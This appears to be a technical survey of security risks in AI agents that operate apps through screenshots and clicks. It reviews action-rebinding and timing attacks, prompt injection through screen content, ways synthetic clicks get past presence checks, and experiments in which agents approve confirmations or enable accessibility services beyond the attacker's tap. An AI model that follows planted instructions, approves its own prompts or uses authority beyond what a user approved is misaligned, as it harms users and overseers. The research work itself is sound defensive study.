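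Sandboxes also stop apps from operating one another. Microsoft's *AppContainer isolation* lists the protections of the Windows app container, one of which prevents an app from affecting other apps' windows. The chat app in the example only displays a message, but the agent reads that message and presses buttons in the notes app. The stranger's text therefore affects an app that the chat app can't operate.

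The agent can't change the notes app's code or memory. If a banking app limits transfers to $500 a day, the limit applies to the agent as well. The stranger also has less control than someone whose malware had the same access, because the agent may ignore the message.

### Using other apps' permissions

An agent that lacks permission to use the phone's location can open a chat app that has it and press the button that shares the user's location. The system gives the app the location because the user granted the app that permission. The agent can in effect use the permissions of every app it operates, as far as the apps' controls allow.

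Agents bypass credential isolation in much the same way. Microsoft explains that the app container ties credentials to one combination of user and app, so the app cannot impersonate the user elsewhere. An agent doesn't need to take the chat app's credentials, because the app is already logged in and uses them itself.

Denying an agent one route to a resource may achieve little if the agent can reach it through another app. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. Their access checks were in individual tools, so an agent could still use the command shell to make a file change that the file tool had refused. On a phone, an agent without camera permission might likewise take a picture through a chat app that has it.

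Users can still limit an agent's reach by revoking an app's permissions. If a user revokes the chat app's location access, the agent can't get the location from that app either, but the user also loses the features that rely on that access.

### Moving data between apps

Sandboxed apps normally exchange data through a few channels that the operating system controls, such as the clipboard, the share menu and the file picker. The system can involve the user in these exchanges. With a file picker, for example, the user selects a file and the app receives only that one. The agent in the example uses none of these channels. The door code reaches the model in a screenshot and comes out as keystrokes, and the operating system has no record connecting the two. A filter that compared the text in the screenshot with the text typed could easily miss the code, because the model can spell out the digits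 or translate the note.

Android also has a more controlled route called AppFunctions, which lets an app declare functions that an assistant can run without using the screen. *Android intelligent OS core modules* (utzcoz, 2026), an analysis of Android's source code, describes how a system service checks each call. Android records access separately for each pair of agent and app, and an app can grant temporary access to particular files in its response. The notes app could therefore give the agent one note without exposing the others.

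Android checks whether the agent may use the notes app and, separately, whether it may use the chat app. If the user has granted both, the agent can take text from one app and put it into the other, because neither check controls what the agent does with text it has already read.

The notes app's lack of network access offers little protection once the agent copies its text into the chat app. An Android app that hasn't declared the network permission can't open a connection, and the Windows app container can grant internet access separately from local network access. Those rules restrict the notes app's code but don't cover copies of its text elsewhere. Blocking the agent's own connection wouldn't stop the leak either, because the chat app sends the message.

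If the agent's model runs on a company's servers, the door code leaves the phone even earlier. The agent uploads the screenshot so that the model can choose the next action, even if no one is trying to steal the code. The user may trust the agent's developer with the code, but someone who chose an offline notes app might not expect the upload. Running the model on the device would avoid the upload.

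A malicious notes app with no network access could also use the agent to send the user's notes to its developer. The app could display an instruction to paste the notes into a web form, and the data would get out if the agent complied.

### Who pressed Send

The chat company's server correctly records that a message came from the user's account on the user's phone, but not that an agent pressed Send. Jones and colleagues encountered this problem when they tested Operator, OpenAI's earlier web-browsing agent. They placed a button labeled "Enter the blog" over a hidden form on another site. Operator clicked the button and triggered a simulated payment, and the logs did not show whether Operator or the user had clicked. A customer disputing a real payment of this kind would have difficulty proving what happened, and the bank would have difficulty spotting a false complaint.

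The agent's own history might help, but it is weak evidence if an attacker has manipulated the agent. Li and colleagues point out that coding agents write their own audit logs. All three agents they tested also accepted a forged entry in a saved session as a message from the user.

Operating systems have started to keep separate records of what agents do. Android keeps a log of AppFunctions calls for seven days, including the agent, the target app, the time and whether the call came from a user's request or a schedule. In the early 2026 code, utzcoz found no comparable history for Computer Control, Android's feature for agents that use the screen. Android did track which apps an agent was operating so that the home screen could mark them.

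On Windows, an agent can work in a separate session under its own account, and Windows then attributes everything in that session to the agent (Microsoft, *Windows platform security for AI agents*, 2026). Microsoft announced this feature in preview as part of a set of containers. An analyst quoted in Cloud Native Now's *Microsoft Introduces Execution Containers to Keep AI Agents in Check* cautioned that the preview was not yet a security boundary.

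The other approach leaves the agent in the user's session. According to Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows*, the system can tag the processes that an agent drives. A tag on the agent's own process may not help if the agent clicks Send in Outlook, because Outlook, a separate process, sends the email.

Microsoft has also added a field to the sign-in logs of Entra, its identity service for organizations, to distinguish agents from people. The field helps when an agent signs in under an identity that Entra recognizes as an agent's, but an agent using a browser where the user is already logged in may never create a log entry marked that way.

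### Counting the flows

An agent can move data from any app it can use to any other, so access to n apps opens n(n − 1) one-way flows. An agent with access to 40 apps opens 40 × 39 = 1,560 flows, while one limited to six, as in a Computer Control session, opens 6 × 5 = 30. Giving the first agent a 41st app would add 80 flows, one in each direction between the new app and each of the other 40.

The figure of 30 depends on Android enforcing the list of apps. utzcoz found a strict mode that allows only the target apps and an older mode that allows everything except Android's permission dialogs. e Foundation, which develops its own version of Android, published a copy of the code that also has a switch for a "relaxed" policy.

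The limit also applies to one session at a time. If an agent uses six apps today and six different ones tomorrow, the two sessions open a total of 60 flows between apps. If the agent remembers today's data, it can also carry information from any of today's apps to any of tomorrow's, which adds 36 more.

These totals are upper bounds. A calculator has little worth stealing, and a game may have nowhere to put a stolen password. Some apps, such as a calendar and a mail program from the same company, already share data without an agent. An agent usually opens only the apps it needs for a task, and it may refuse a planted instruction. If it opened each of 40 apps only once, it could carry information only from earlier apps to later ones, which would halve the total to 780.

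An attacker who wants to steal data needs a flow from private information to an app that can send it out. Suppose 12 of the 40 apps display private data, and five of them can send messages to strangers. Each of the five can receive data from the 11 others, so there are 55 such flows. Even this count is a poor measure of the possible harm, because one route from a password manager to a web form could matter more than all the rest. The count also excludes leaks within a single app, such as an agent forwarding one person's email to another.

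### How much access tasks need

Most tasks need only a small part of the access an agent has. Huang, Asch and colleagues (2026) measured this in *TClone*, using application tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer work. They recorded the files and system calls (requests to the operating system) that each task used, both when the agent program Agent S3 did the task and when a person did it.

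The unrestricted machine offered more than 400 system calls and over 100,000 files. Across a variety of tasks, the agent and the person used about 100 of those calls and orders of magnitude fewer files than were available. Huang and colleagues conclude that giving agents access to the whole system is unnecessary and risky.

The file figure supports this conclusion better than the system call figure. A program can use the same call to save a draft or to overwrite a contract, so an agent limited to the 100 necessary calls could still do a lot of damage. Neither figure covers what an agent can reach through an app's login, such as years of email on a company's server. The person's low numbers also show that ordinary users have far more authority than they need for any one task. An agent inherits that excess authority, and a stranger's text can then influence how the agent uses it.

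### Barriers that still hold

Some protections limit agents as well as ordinary apps. For example, Android developers can mark a window with FLAG_SECURE, which blocks screenshots of the window and keeps it off displays that Android classifies as insecure, such as a television. Google's *Secure sensitive activities* suggests the flag for banking apps and password managers.

The flag only helps if the app's developer has set it. Pen Test Partners' *Android AI UX is great until it leaks your data* found that Circle to Search, Google's tool for looking up something on the screen, works on every screen that lacks the flag, including contacts and photos. The door codes would lack this protection unless the notes app's developer had set the flag.

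Computer Control runs apps on a virtual display, so the effect of FLAG_SECURE depends on whether Android considers that display secure. Google's developer guide for Computer Control doesn't specify this. In e Foundation's copy of Android, the general code for virtual devices can notify the controlling app when a protected window appears. An assistant could respond by handing control to the user.

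FLAG_SECURE hides a window's image but not its accessibility tree. Micro Focus' *Android secure layout*, a help page for app testers, recommends using an accessibility inspector on screens that the flag protects. Developers can restrict this access with a second flag, `accessibilityDataSensitive`, which hides content from services that are not accessibility tools. On Android 16, it also stops those services from interacting with the content, according to Google's *Enhancing Android security*. Google applies this protection automatically wherever a developer has turned on a certain defense against clickjacking.

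The second flag does not block screenshots, and Computer Control works through screenshots and simulated taps, so a developer who wants to hide a screen from both kinds of agent needs at least these two flags. Real screen readers can still read the content.

Protection from screen capture varies more on desktop computers. Windows programs can remove a window from captures or make it appear as a black rectangle, as Orlov explains on Product Hunt. macOS has a similar setting, but a developer's forum post, *On macOS 15.4+, NSWindow with kCGWindowSharingStateSharingNone still captured by ScreenCaptureKit* (2025), reports that Apple's capture software still recorded a window that used it. On Linux, neither X11 nor Wayland gives apps such a setting, according to Abedini's *Invisible window research*.

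Abedini writes about online exams, where a student can use a hidden window that the monitoring software doesn't detect. A screenshot-based agent can't see such a window either. If the window covers a button on the screen, the button may still appear in the agent's screenshot, but the agent's click will land on the hidden window.

Separate user accounts still protect people from each other's agents. An agent running under one person's account can't open another person's private files on the same computer unless it has administrator rights. A family that shares one account doesn't get this protection. Microsoft has begun to separate users from their own agents in the same way. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes a preview in which an agent has its own account and can request access to six of the user's folders, including Documents and Downloads. Microsoft's *Securing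 AI agents on Windows* (2025) specifies that this is a standard account, so it has no administrator rights.

Windows still blocks clicks from an agent at the ordinary integrity level on the windows of administrator programs. Under Microsoft's principles for Windows agents, an agent should have only the privileges it needs, including any administrator rights, for a limited time, and never more than the user who started it.

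Agents also can't copy keys that never leave the hardware. A security chip or a separate hardware key can store the secret behind a login and sign requests without revealing it to any app, so an agent can't read the secret from the screen and give it to a thief to use on another machine. But the agent can use a session that the user has already opened. Google says that Gemini may ask the user to take over when an app requires signing in. Once the user has signed in and handed control back, the agent can continue in the account without the key. Some services ask for the key again before a payment, and some keys work only after a touch or a fingerprint, which an agent can't provide by clicking on the screen.

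## User-presence checks and synthetic input

A user-presence check allows an action only if a person has just clicked, tapped or otherwise shown they are there. A security key that needs a touch is a strict example, but most checks accept an ordinary click on the screen. Their designers were mainly worried about web pages and malware acting without the user's knowledge. An agent is a harder case because the user has asked it to click but may not see a given click.

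### A button the system owns

In 2012, Roesner and colleagues argued that a click can be better evidence of consent than the answer to a prompt, because someone who presses a camera button has already shown what they want and when they want it. At the time, Android listed an app's permissions at installation, and once the user accepted a list that included the camera, the app could use it at any time. iOS asked when an app first requested access. If the user was already trying to take a picture, the prompt seemed pointless, and pointless prompts taught people to ignore prompts in general.

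Their proposal, user-driven access control, turns that press into the permission. The operating system owns the button, which the researchers call an access control gadget, and an app reserves a space for it in its own window. Taking one photo works like this:

1. The app asks the system to place a camera button in its window. The button belongs to a resource monitor, a privileged program that alone can use the camera. The app cannot change how the button looks.
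2. The user clicks the button. The system sends the click to the resource monitor and identifies the app that contains the button.
3. The monitor takes the picture and immediately gives it to the app. The app never controls the camera, so it cannot wait and take a picture of something else.

If the app drew an imitation of the button, clicking it would grant nothing. The system can also treat a keyboard shortcut as permission, so that Ctrl-V lets one app read the clipboard once. Some apps need access that isn't tied to a click, but the researchers found only 5 percent of the popular Android apps they studied needed it permanently.

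The design assumes that a person makes the click, so the system accepts input only from physical devices and does not let one app generate input for another. A system-wide agent could not work under that rule. If the system made an exception for the agent, a message that got the agent to press the camera button would also grant access to the camera.

The design also assumes that the person saw the real button. The system activates a button only when it is opaque, fully visible and has stayed in the same place for at least 200 milliseconds, which gives a person time to react. An agent acts on a screenshot that may be several seconds old, so a button could meet the 200-millisecond rule and still be missing from the screenshot. Even a current screenshot can mislead an agent. Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Secure-CUA* that an attacker who controls some of the content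 on the screen can use visual cues to direct an agent's click to the wrong target.

### Overhaul: permission from recent input

Developers would have to rewrite their apps to use these buttons. In 2016, Onarlioglu, Robertson and Kirda, in *Overhaul*, described a weaker check for existing Linux programs. They observed that a legitimate program usually turns on the microphone just after the user clicks in it. Overhaul blocks the microphone, camera, clipboard and screen contents by default and grants access as follows:

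1. The user clicks in a program at time t. The X server, which handles input under X11, verifies that the click came from a physical device.
2. The X server reports the program and the time to the kernel.
3. The program requests the microphone at time t + n. The kernel grants the request if n is less than a fixed threshold.
4. An alert appears above all other windows, with a picture that the user chose in advance so that other programs cannot fake the alert.

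The researchers set the threshold at two seconds because thresholds below one second sometimes blocked legitimate programs. They also had to modify the X server to label each event with its origin. One X11 method for sending fake input already marked its events as synthetic, but the XTEST extension, which some Linux agents use, did not.

Overhaul would severely limit an agent. The agent's synthetic clicks would not count as user interaction, so it could not start a video call by clicking a button. Overhaul also protects the screen, so the agent could take screenshots only for about two seconds after the user last interacted with it. The Overhaul paper acknowledges that the system does not support scheduled tasks or unattended programs that need protected resources.

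An agent might still get past Overhaul. Many programs divide their work among several processes, so Overhaul passes the record of a recent click or key press from one process to another whenever they exchange messages. Suppose a user presses Enter to give an agent a task, and within two seconds the agent uses the Linux accessibility interface to press the camera button in a chat app. The request travels over D-Bus, which Overhaul covers, so the user's key press could appear to authorize the camera. The user would see an alert but would not have approved that use of the camera.

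### Browsers

Browsers have a similar check called user activation. For example, a web page cannot open a pop-up window unless the user has just interacted with the page. According to MDN's *Transient activation*, opening a window can also use up the activation, so the page needs another click to open a second one. WebKit's *The User Activation API* describes a short timer for each tab that web pages cannot read directly. In Chrome the timer lasts five seconds. *Browser Basics User Gestures* (Eric, 2020) calls user activation a weak protection because it sometimes grants a privilege the user didn't want and sometimes blocks an action the user wanted.

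A page's own script cannot activate these features with a fake click. Browsers set an event's `isTrusted` property to false if a script created the event. Under the HTML Standard, which Nguyen (2023) quotes in a WebKit bug report, activation requires a trusted event of certain types, such as pressing a mouse button or any key except Esc and reserved shortcuts.

Software outside a web page can generate trusted events, although Google's *Event.isTrusted Sample* describes them as generated by a user action. *RunAgent SuperBrowser* (2026), a paper on a web-browsing agent, reports that Chrome marks clicks sent through its debugging protocol as trusted, but not scripted clicks. *Broken Gates* (2026) found that the agent Browser-Use sends a full sequence of events through the browser's automation protocol, while OpenManus, another agent, can fall back on a scripted click without moving the pointer.

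An operating-system-wide agent can click in a browser without any support from the browser itself. It sends the click through the operating system, and the browser treats it like a click from a mouse.

*SoK* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how attackers can reach a browser's code, classifies clicks and key presses as input that a remote attacker controls only to a limited extent, because a user has to take part. An agent that follows instructions on the attacker's page can provide those clicks itself, which weakens the assumption that the attacker's control is limited.

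### Phones, desktops and security keys

Android can ignore a tap on a sensitive dialog while another app's window covers it, but this check doesn't verify that a person touched the screen. Malware has used accessibility services to press the buttons in permission dialogs.

Apple has repeatedly had to repair its defenses against fake clicks. In Objective-See's *Synthetic Reality* (2018), the security researcher Patrick Wardle describes Mac malware from 2011 that got past the prompt protecting the keychain, where macOS stores passwords. Adware called Genieo clicked "Allow" on a security prompt to install a browser extension.

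Apple later made some prompts reject synthetic clicks, but prompts for access to the user's location and contacts still accepted them. Even the protected prompts accepted clicks that came from macOS itself, and Wardle found two ways to make the system produce them. One used Mouse Keys, an accessibility feature that lets people click by pressing keys. Wardle's program faked the key press, and macOS, acting as a confused deputy, turned it into a click that the prompt accepted.

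macOS Mojave, released in 2018, began to ignore all synthetic input unless the user had given the program permission to send it. Wardle then found a flaw in how macOS handled a list of apps that were allowed to send clicks. SC Magazine reported that macOS did not properly check whether someone had tampered with those apps, so an attacker could add code to one and use it to click on security prompts.

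When a program asks for administrator rights, Windows normally shows the prompt on the secure desktop, where programs on the user's ordinary desktop cannot draw or click. An agent running on the ordinary desktop therefore cannot approve the request. However, an administrator can move the prompt to the ordinary desktop, where a program with UI Access may be able to operate it. Windows also doesn't use the secure desktop for everyday actions, so an agent can email a contract or delete a folder without triggering it.

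Security keys and passkeys can require an action away from the screen. A passkey is a secret key that a device uses to sign a one-time challenge from a website. The signed reply can show that the device tested for a person's presence. The website can also require the device to verify the user with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. However, some password managers store passkeys in software and accept a click in their own window, which an agent may be able to make.

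| Check | What it accepts | What happens to an agent's input |
|---|---|---|
| Browser user activation | A recent trusted click or key press | It passes if the agent uses the operating system or the browser's debugging protocol. Scripted clicks are marked as untrusted |
| Android permission dialog | A tap while nothing covers the dialog | An accessibility service may be able to press the button. Computer Control could not reach the dialog in the early 2026 version |
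| macOS permission prompt | A click that macOS does not consider synthetic | macOS is supposed to block it, though researchers have found ways around this |
| Windows secure desktop | A response on a separate desktop | It cannot reach the prompt |
| Hardware security key | A touch on the key | It cannot produce the touch |

### Unrecognized and authorized clicks

An agent's click can pass a user-presence check because the system mistakes it for a person's. This happens in a browser when the click arrives through the operating system. Labeling the click as synthetic would at least let the browser treat it differently.

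On a Mac, an agent's click may go through even though macOS has identified it as software-generated, because the user gave the agent permission to click in other apps. Better detection would not change that. The permission covers ordinary buttons, but also a "Delete permanently?" dialog that a developer added to make a person stop and think. Someone has to decide whether permission to operate an app includes permission to answer its confirmations.

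Agents can now work when nobody is at the computer. MacRumors' *OpenAI's Codex Can Now Use Your Mac Even When It's Locked* (2026) reports that Codex can take a task sent from a user's phone and operate apps on a Mac whose screen is off and locked. An app that treats a click as a sign that someone is present would be wrong here, even though the owner approved the agent's access.

Websites can sometimes tell agents from people by how they move the mouse and click. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) found that agents using browser automation produced very few mouse movements and held the button down for almost exactly the same time on every click. Detection of this kind is still a guess based on typical behavior, and agents that bypass the browser's automation interfaces may behave differently. *ActReal* (Wang, Guo et al., 2026) shows that agents with system-level access to a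 phone can imitate a human user's touch signals.

### Agents that answer their own prompts

At a 2025 meeting of the standards body W3C, a participant pointed out that if a website asks for confirmation, an agent "can just click 'yes'" (*Agentic Browsing and the Web's Security Model*, 2025). In a similar case shown by Jones and colleagues, OpenAI's Operator clicked a disguised button and triggered a simulated payment. These examples show that a click on a confirmation button is poor evidence of human consent, though they don't show how often agents confirm things users don't want in normal use.

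Developers try to stop agents from approving their own actions. OpenAI prevents Codex from operating terminals or the Codex app, because Codex could use them to get around its security rules. OpenAI also says Codex cannot log in as an administrator or approve the computer's security and privacy prompts. Anthropic leaves the terminal out of Claude's screenshots so that prompts in the user's session cannot influence the model.

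A user's own key press can also have an unintended effect, because Esc both stops Claude and often closes dialogs. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), the software intercepts the key press so that on-screen content cannot use it to dismiss a dialog.

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes several points at which Chrome's built-in agent asks the user for confirmation. Before the agent visits certain banking or medical sites, Chrome checks the address against a list and asks the user. It also asks before using a saved password to sign in, and the model cannot read the password directly. Before a purchase or a message, the agent "will try to pause" and ask for permission or let the user complete the last step. The list check is deterministic, but the agent could fail to recognize that an unusual button makes a purchase.

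### Confirmations outside the agent's reach

A confirmation shows that a person agreed only if the agent cannot provide it. A web page cannot draw in the browser's own toolbar, so a prompt there may be safe from the page, but an agent that controls the whole desktop can click it. The operating system would have to block the agent's input to the prompt, as macOS tries to do, or show the prompt on a separate desktop, as Windows does.

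Biometrics are harder for an agent to provide. A fingerprint shows that a particular person touched the sensor, not that they understood the request. Face recognition is weaker evidence of intent because people look at their screens anyway. Apple Pay therefore requires a double press of the side button on iPhones with Face ID, so that a glance alone can't approve a payment.

A second device can also keep the confirmation away from the agent. If an agent is using a laptop, a bank could show the amount and recipient on the customer's phone and ask for approval there. This is less useful if the agent can reach the phone, for example through iPhone Mirroring. Many people receive text messages on their computers, where an agent could read a one-time code.

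Labeling an agent's input would let apps decide when to ask for more evidence. *Declarative API* (Klepper and Beaufort, 2026) describes an experimental Chrome feature that lets a website offer its forms to agents. By default, the agent can fill in a form but the user has to click Submit. If the site lets the agent submit the form, the browser sets the `agentInvoked` property to true. The site could then, for example, accept a restaurant booking but ask for a passkey before changing a bank account.

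In *Early Feedback from the Angular Team*, a developer points out that the label doesn't reveal the agent's involvement when the agent fills in a form and a person submits it. An agent that works through the screen could also ignore this feature and click Submit itself, and the website would probably treat this as an ordinary submission. A more reliable label would have to come from the operating system, which handles the agent's input before the browser receives it.

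Strict rules for synthetic input can also harm people who cannot use a mouse or keyboard. In *Add support for emitting isTrusted=true events from the chrome extension content script*, a developer complains that browser extensions for alternative input are almost impossible to build because the browser marks their clicks as untrusted. Chrome's debugging interface can send trusted clicks, but it is meant for debugging and disrupts the page. A person may be choosing every click that software generates, so marking clicks only as synthetic would not distinguish that person from an agent working alone.

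### Approval by habit

Even if an agent cannot answer a prompt, the user may approve it without reading it. One participant in the W3C meeting called confirmation fatigue the biggest problem with keeping a person involved. Onarlioglu and colleagues considered prompts for Overhaul but chose alerts instead, because people often ignore prompts or turn them off.

User-driven access control avoided most permission prompts by treating clicks that people were going to make anyway as evidence of their intent. When an agent makes those clicks, the system loses that evidence and has to prompt the user. If it prompts for every message and purchase, the user has to follow the work closely, and the agent saves less time.

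The system can ask less often by prompting the user only before actions that spend money or are hard to undo. For example, it might let an agent add groceries to a cart and ask the user only before payment. Another participant in the W3C meeting suggested asking at the start of a task, so the user could allow the agent to use Gmail and leave everything else logged out. The user then decides only once, but before anyone knows which messages the agent will read or send.

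### Approving one action and getting another

Even a careful user can approve the wrong action if the prompt shows only the agent's summary. Suppose an agent asks whether to pay a courier $40, and the user agrees. The website's form might contain a thief's account number, or the page might change the number after the user approves. The user could not notice either problem from the summary.

*The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) argues that in such cases "a human in the loop guards nothing". It proposes a browser prompt that works as follows:

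1. The browser reads the action from the page's underlying structure and does not rely on the agent's description.
2. It shows the details in its own interface, where the web page cannot hide or change them.
3. It ties the user's approval to that exact action.
4. Just before carrying out the action, it checks the details again. If the page has changed them, the approval no longer applies.

In the example, the user could see the thief's account number before approving, and changing the number afterward would stop the payment. But unless the operating system protected the prompt, an operating-system-wide agent could still click it.

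Desktop apps are harder to check in this way. When an agent clicks Send, the operating system can detect where the click landed but may not be able to determine which message the app will send, or to whom. The app would have to report those details to a trusted part of the system before acting. Apps that declare their actions to an assistant already provide some of this information, but old programs that an agent can operate only through their on-screen interface do not.

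An accurate prompt also cannot show whether a payment is justified, so it would not stop a user who believed a false claim that a delivery fee was due.

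## Experiments on turning an agent against other apps

Researchers have tested two main ways to turn an agent's access against the apps it operates. One is to influence the model's decisions, usually by planting instructions in what it reads. The other is to change what the agent's click lands on without influencing its decision. Nearly all the evidence comes from test devices and simulated apps, but in August 2025 malware used its victims' AI tools in a real attack.

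### Action rebinding on Android

If another app comes to the front during the delay between an agent's screenshot and its tap, the tap goes to that app. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, because what the program checked has changed by the time the program acts.

Qian, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, built an attack on this delay and called it action rebinding. In their example, a user asks an agent to write something down in a notes app that an attacker has made:

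1. The agent opens the notes app, takes a screenshot and decides to tap the button for a new note.
2. While the model is deciding, the notes app opens a shopping app, which Android allows without special permission.
3. The shopping app's Purchase button appears where the new-note button was.
4. The agent taps and buys something.

The attacker's app had none of Android's "dangerous" permissions, which protect things such as contacts and text messages. The app could not send a text or take a photo itself, but the agent could do both through other apps.

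Qian and colleagues tested six open-source agents: Mobile-Agent-v3, Droidrun, mobile-use, AppAgent, mobiagent and AutoGLM. AutoGLM ran on its own model, and agents that allowed a choice of model ran on Qwen3-VL-Plus. The average delay between screenshot and tap ranged from 4.18 to 15.43 seconds, depending on the agent and the task. "User-Driven Access Control" treats 200 milliseconds as enough time for a person to react to a changed button, so even the shortest average delay gave the attacker about 20 times as long.

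The researchers tried 15 harmful tasks, including sending a text message, deleting files and making a purchase. The attack worked in 80 of the 88 supported combinations of agent and task. Redirecting a single tap always succeeded. Longer attacks also needed the agent to treat each misdirected tap as an error and return to the attacker's app. Three of the five agents tested for this always returned, and the other two did so 45.7 percent of the time.

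Confirmation dialogs stopped many attacks at first. When a dialog about deleting files appeared without explanation, the agents accepted it in only one of 60 trials. When the attacker's app first displayed a message about clearing cached files, they accepted it in 34 of 60. The paper's introduction reports a rise from 0 to 100 percent, but only AutoGLM reached 100 percent, and two agents accepted the dialog three times in ten. The message about cached files also influences the model's decision, so this part of the attack is closer to prompt injection than Qian and colleagues suggest.

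Some agents did more than the attacker's tap required. Once the app had opened Android's accessibility settings, agents often went through the remaining steps to turn on an accessibility service for it. This could give an app with no dangerous permissions lasting access to nearly every other app on the phone.

In the basic attack, the model reads the screen correctly and makes a sensible choice. A detector that searches for planted instructions finds none, and training the model to ignore strangers' commands doesn't help. The attack could also work on an agent that fixed its plan before reading any untrusted content, since the attacker never changes the plan.

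Qian and colleagues did not test a defense of their own, but they found that restricting an agent to certain apps made the attack more reliable, because the agent treated the unexpected app as an error and went straight back to the attacker's app. That restriction relied on the agent to follow it, unlike the app list in Android's Computer Control. Even with that list, an attack that swaps between two approved apps might still work.

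### The same delay on a desktop

*Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) tested this weakness on a Linux desktop. An agent using Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.51 seconds between screenshot and click across ten ordinary tasks. Xu's attacker starts with more access than the one on Android, because it already has a program running under the user's account in the same desktop session.

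The program waited one second after the agent's screenshot and then made one of the changes below. Xu ran 45 trials of each attack per model.

| Change after the screenshot | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4o | Qwen3.6-plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A window covers the whole screen | 66.7% | 100% | 100% |
| A hidden window appears over the button | 100% | 57.8% | 0% |
| An invisible layer in the web page catches the click | 100% | 91.1% | 100% |

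Small banners and dialog boxes were much less effective, and redirected none of Claude's clicks in 90 trials. Xu had positioned the hidden window for Claude, and Qwen aimed slightly below the place where Claude usually clicked, so Qwen's score of zero doesn't show that it noticed the window. An attacker who had studied Qwen could move the window to where Qwen clicks.

Xu's defense takes another screenshot just before each click. It compares the area around the target, the rest of the screen and the list of open windows with their earlier state, and cancels the click if they have changed too much. The check took less than a tenth of a second. With Claude, it stopped all 180 attacks that used windows or dialogs and raised no false alarms in 30 normal trials. But 44 of the 45 attacks that used the invisible layer succeeded, because the layer left the screen looking the same.

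The defense also shortens the delay but doesn't eliminate it, so an attacker who could time a change to the last fraction of a second might still succeed. It may cause more false alarms in everyday use than it did in testing, because it cancels a click when as little as 0.2 percent of the screen outside the target area has changed, and a playing video could easily exceed that.

The experiment shows that clicks can miss their targets, but not that the attacker gains much when they do. In the hidden-window attack, the click landed in a window belonging to the attacker's own program, which gets no new permission from being clicked. On Android, the tap landed in another app and used that app's authority. If the desktop used X11, Xu's attacker could also have faked clicks in other programs directly. Wayland blocks that, so a hijacked agent would be more useful to an attacker there.

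### The visual confused deputy

In *Visual Confused Deputy*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) group these timing attacks with other cases in which an agent clicks something other than the target its model chose. The model may get a button's location wrong, someone may alter the screenshot before the model receives it, or the screen may change before the click. They call each of these a visual confused deputy.

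The visual definition is broader than Hardy's idea of a program that uses its authority for someone who lacks it. An agent that aims for Save but hits Delete meets the visual definition even though no outsider was involved. Such an accident can do as much damage as an attack, but nobody gains any authority from it.

To show that an attacker could exploit the problem, Liu and colleagues built a mock dashboard for a security team. A compromised agent program swapped the images of two buttons in the screenshot given to the model. "Acknowledge Alert" then appeared where the real screen had a button for resetting an administrator's credentials, and a click there opened the reset dialog. This was a proof of concept, and they reported no success rate over repeated runs.

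The attacker already controls the software that sends the agent's clicks, so it could press the reset button without deceiving the model. The swap mainly disguises the attack as an ordinary mistake. Liu and colleagues argue that the disguise is convincing because agents misclick so often, and cite a 2025 benchmark in which 56.7 percent of actions missed their targets. Newer models have since replaced the ones it tested, so that figure is a poor guide to how often current agents misclick.

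The defense runs outside the agent and makes two checks before each click. One compares an image of the target with examples of permitted and restricted buttons, and the other examines the model's stated reason for clicking. In 1,040 simulated clicks on screenshots from professional software, the best combination blocked 87.4 percent of the wrong clicks but also 11.2 percent of the correct ones. In a smaller test, it blocked all seven harmful actions and two of six safe ones, including a legitimate click on Send.

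The image check cannot distinguish a harmful use of Send from a normal one because the button looks the same in both. The other check told them apart in all 20 test cases, but it relies on the model's explanation, which may be wrong or come from compromised software. Neither check covers the text an agent types or a series of clicks that are harmful only in combination.

An attacker can also cause misclicks without controlling the agent's software. *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) added harmless-looking icons to 885 screenshots and tested 19 models. The icons contained no malicious instructions and did not cover the correct button. After an icon had drawn a model's click once, the model clicked it again in more than 15 percent of later trials, compared with under 1 percent for randomly placed icons. The software that chose and placed the icons had access to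 the correct button's location and used repeated feedback. A real attacker might do the same with a copy of a familiar app, but would still need a way to put the icons on the victim's screen.

### Instructions in screen content

Zhang, Yu and Yang's *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (2025), first released in 2024, showed early on how easily on-screen content could mislead agents. The agents clicked the researchers' pop-ups 86 percent of the time on average, and telling them to ignore pop-ups was not an effective defense. The models tested are now several generations old.

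In 2025, Jones and colleagues showed that planted content could lead an agent through a series of steps that each looked ordinary, until it ran the attacker's code and gave the attacker control of the agent's container.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MobileProbe*, tested 83 attacks across 12 Android apps, running each three times per agent. In 44 of them, the attacker could only place text where other people's content normally appears, such as in an email, a message or a social media post. In the other 39, the user had installed an unofficial copy of an app, and the attacker could make it display a fake dialog. The researchers compared text adapted from older benchmarks with attacks that their software revised after each failure:

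| Agent | Fixed text | Revised attacks, up to 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with a second model that locates buttons | 8.0% | 86.3% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, a small open model | 34.5% | 85.1% |

A test with fixed attack text would have made the Gemini agents look fairly safe. Some agents also pass such tests because they never open the page that contains the text. When a human expert chose where to put the text, GUI-Owl missed it in 22.9 percent of tasks.

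Revising the attacks after each failure made the largest difference. Without that step, the success rate against Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 85.1 to 28.5 percent. The researchers' software could run the agent on the same task beforehand and analyze its steps. A stranger sending an email to someone's phone doesn't get that feedback, but could test the attack on another phone with the same agent.

Some of these success rates are weaker evidence than others. For the fake dialogs, the researchers counted a click on Accept as success, whether or not any harm followed. For text meant only to disrupt a task, they counted any failure of the task, although Gemini failed 45.4 percent of tasks without an attack. Attacks meant to steal data or make unauthorized changes succeeded between 85 and 92 percent of the time, and those rates don't count ordinary task failures as successes.

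Attacks succeeded about 89 to 92 percent of the time in tasks that involved several apps, compared with 76 to 82 percent in tasks that involved one. Jin and colleagues suggest that frequent switching between apps makes it harder for an agent to judge what it sees. In roughly two-thirds of the successful attacks they checked on the Gemini agents, the agent also completed the user's original task, so the user might not notice anything wrong. The researchers recommend comparing on-screen instructions with the user's request and monitoring for unexpected data transfers, but they did not test either defense.

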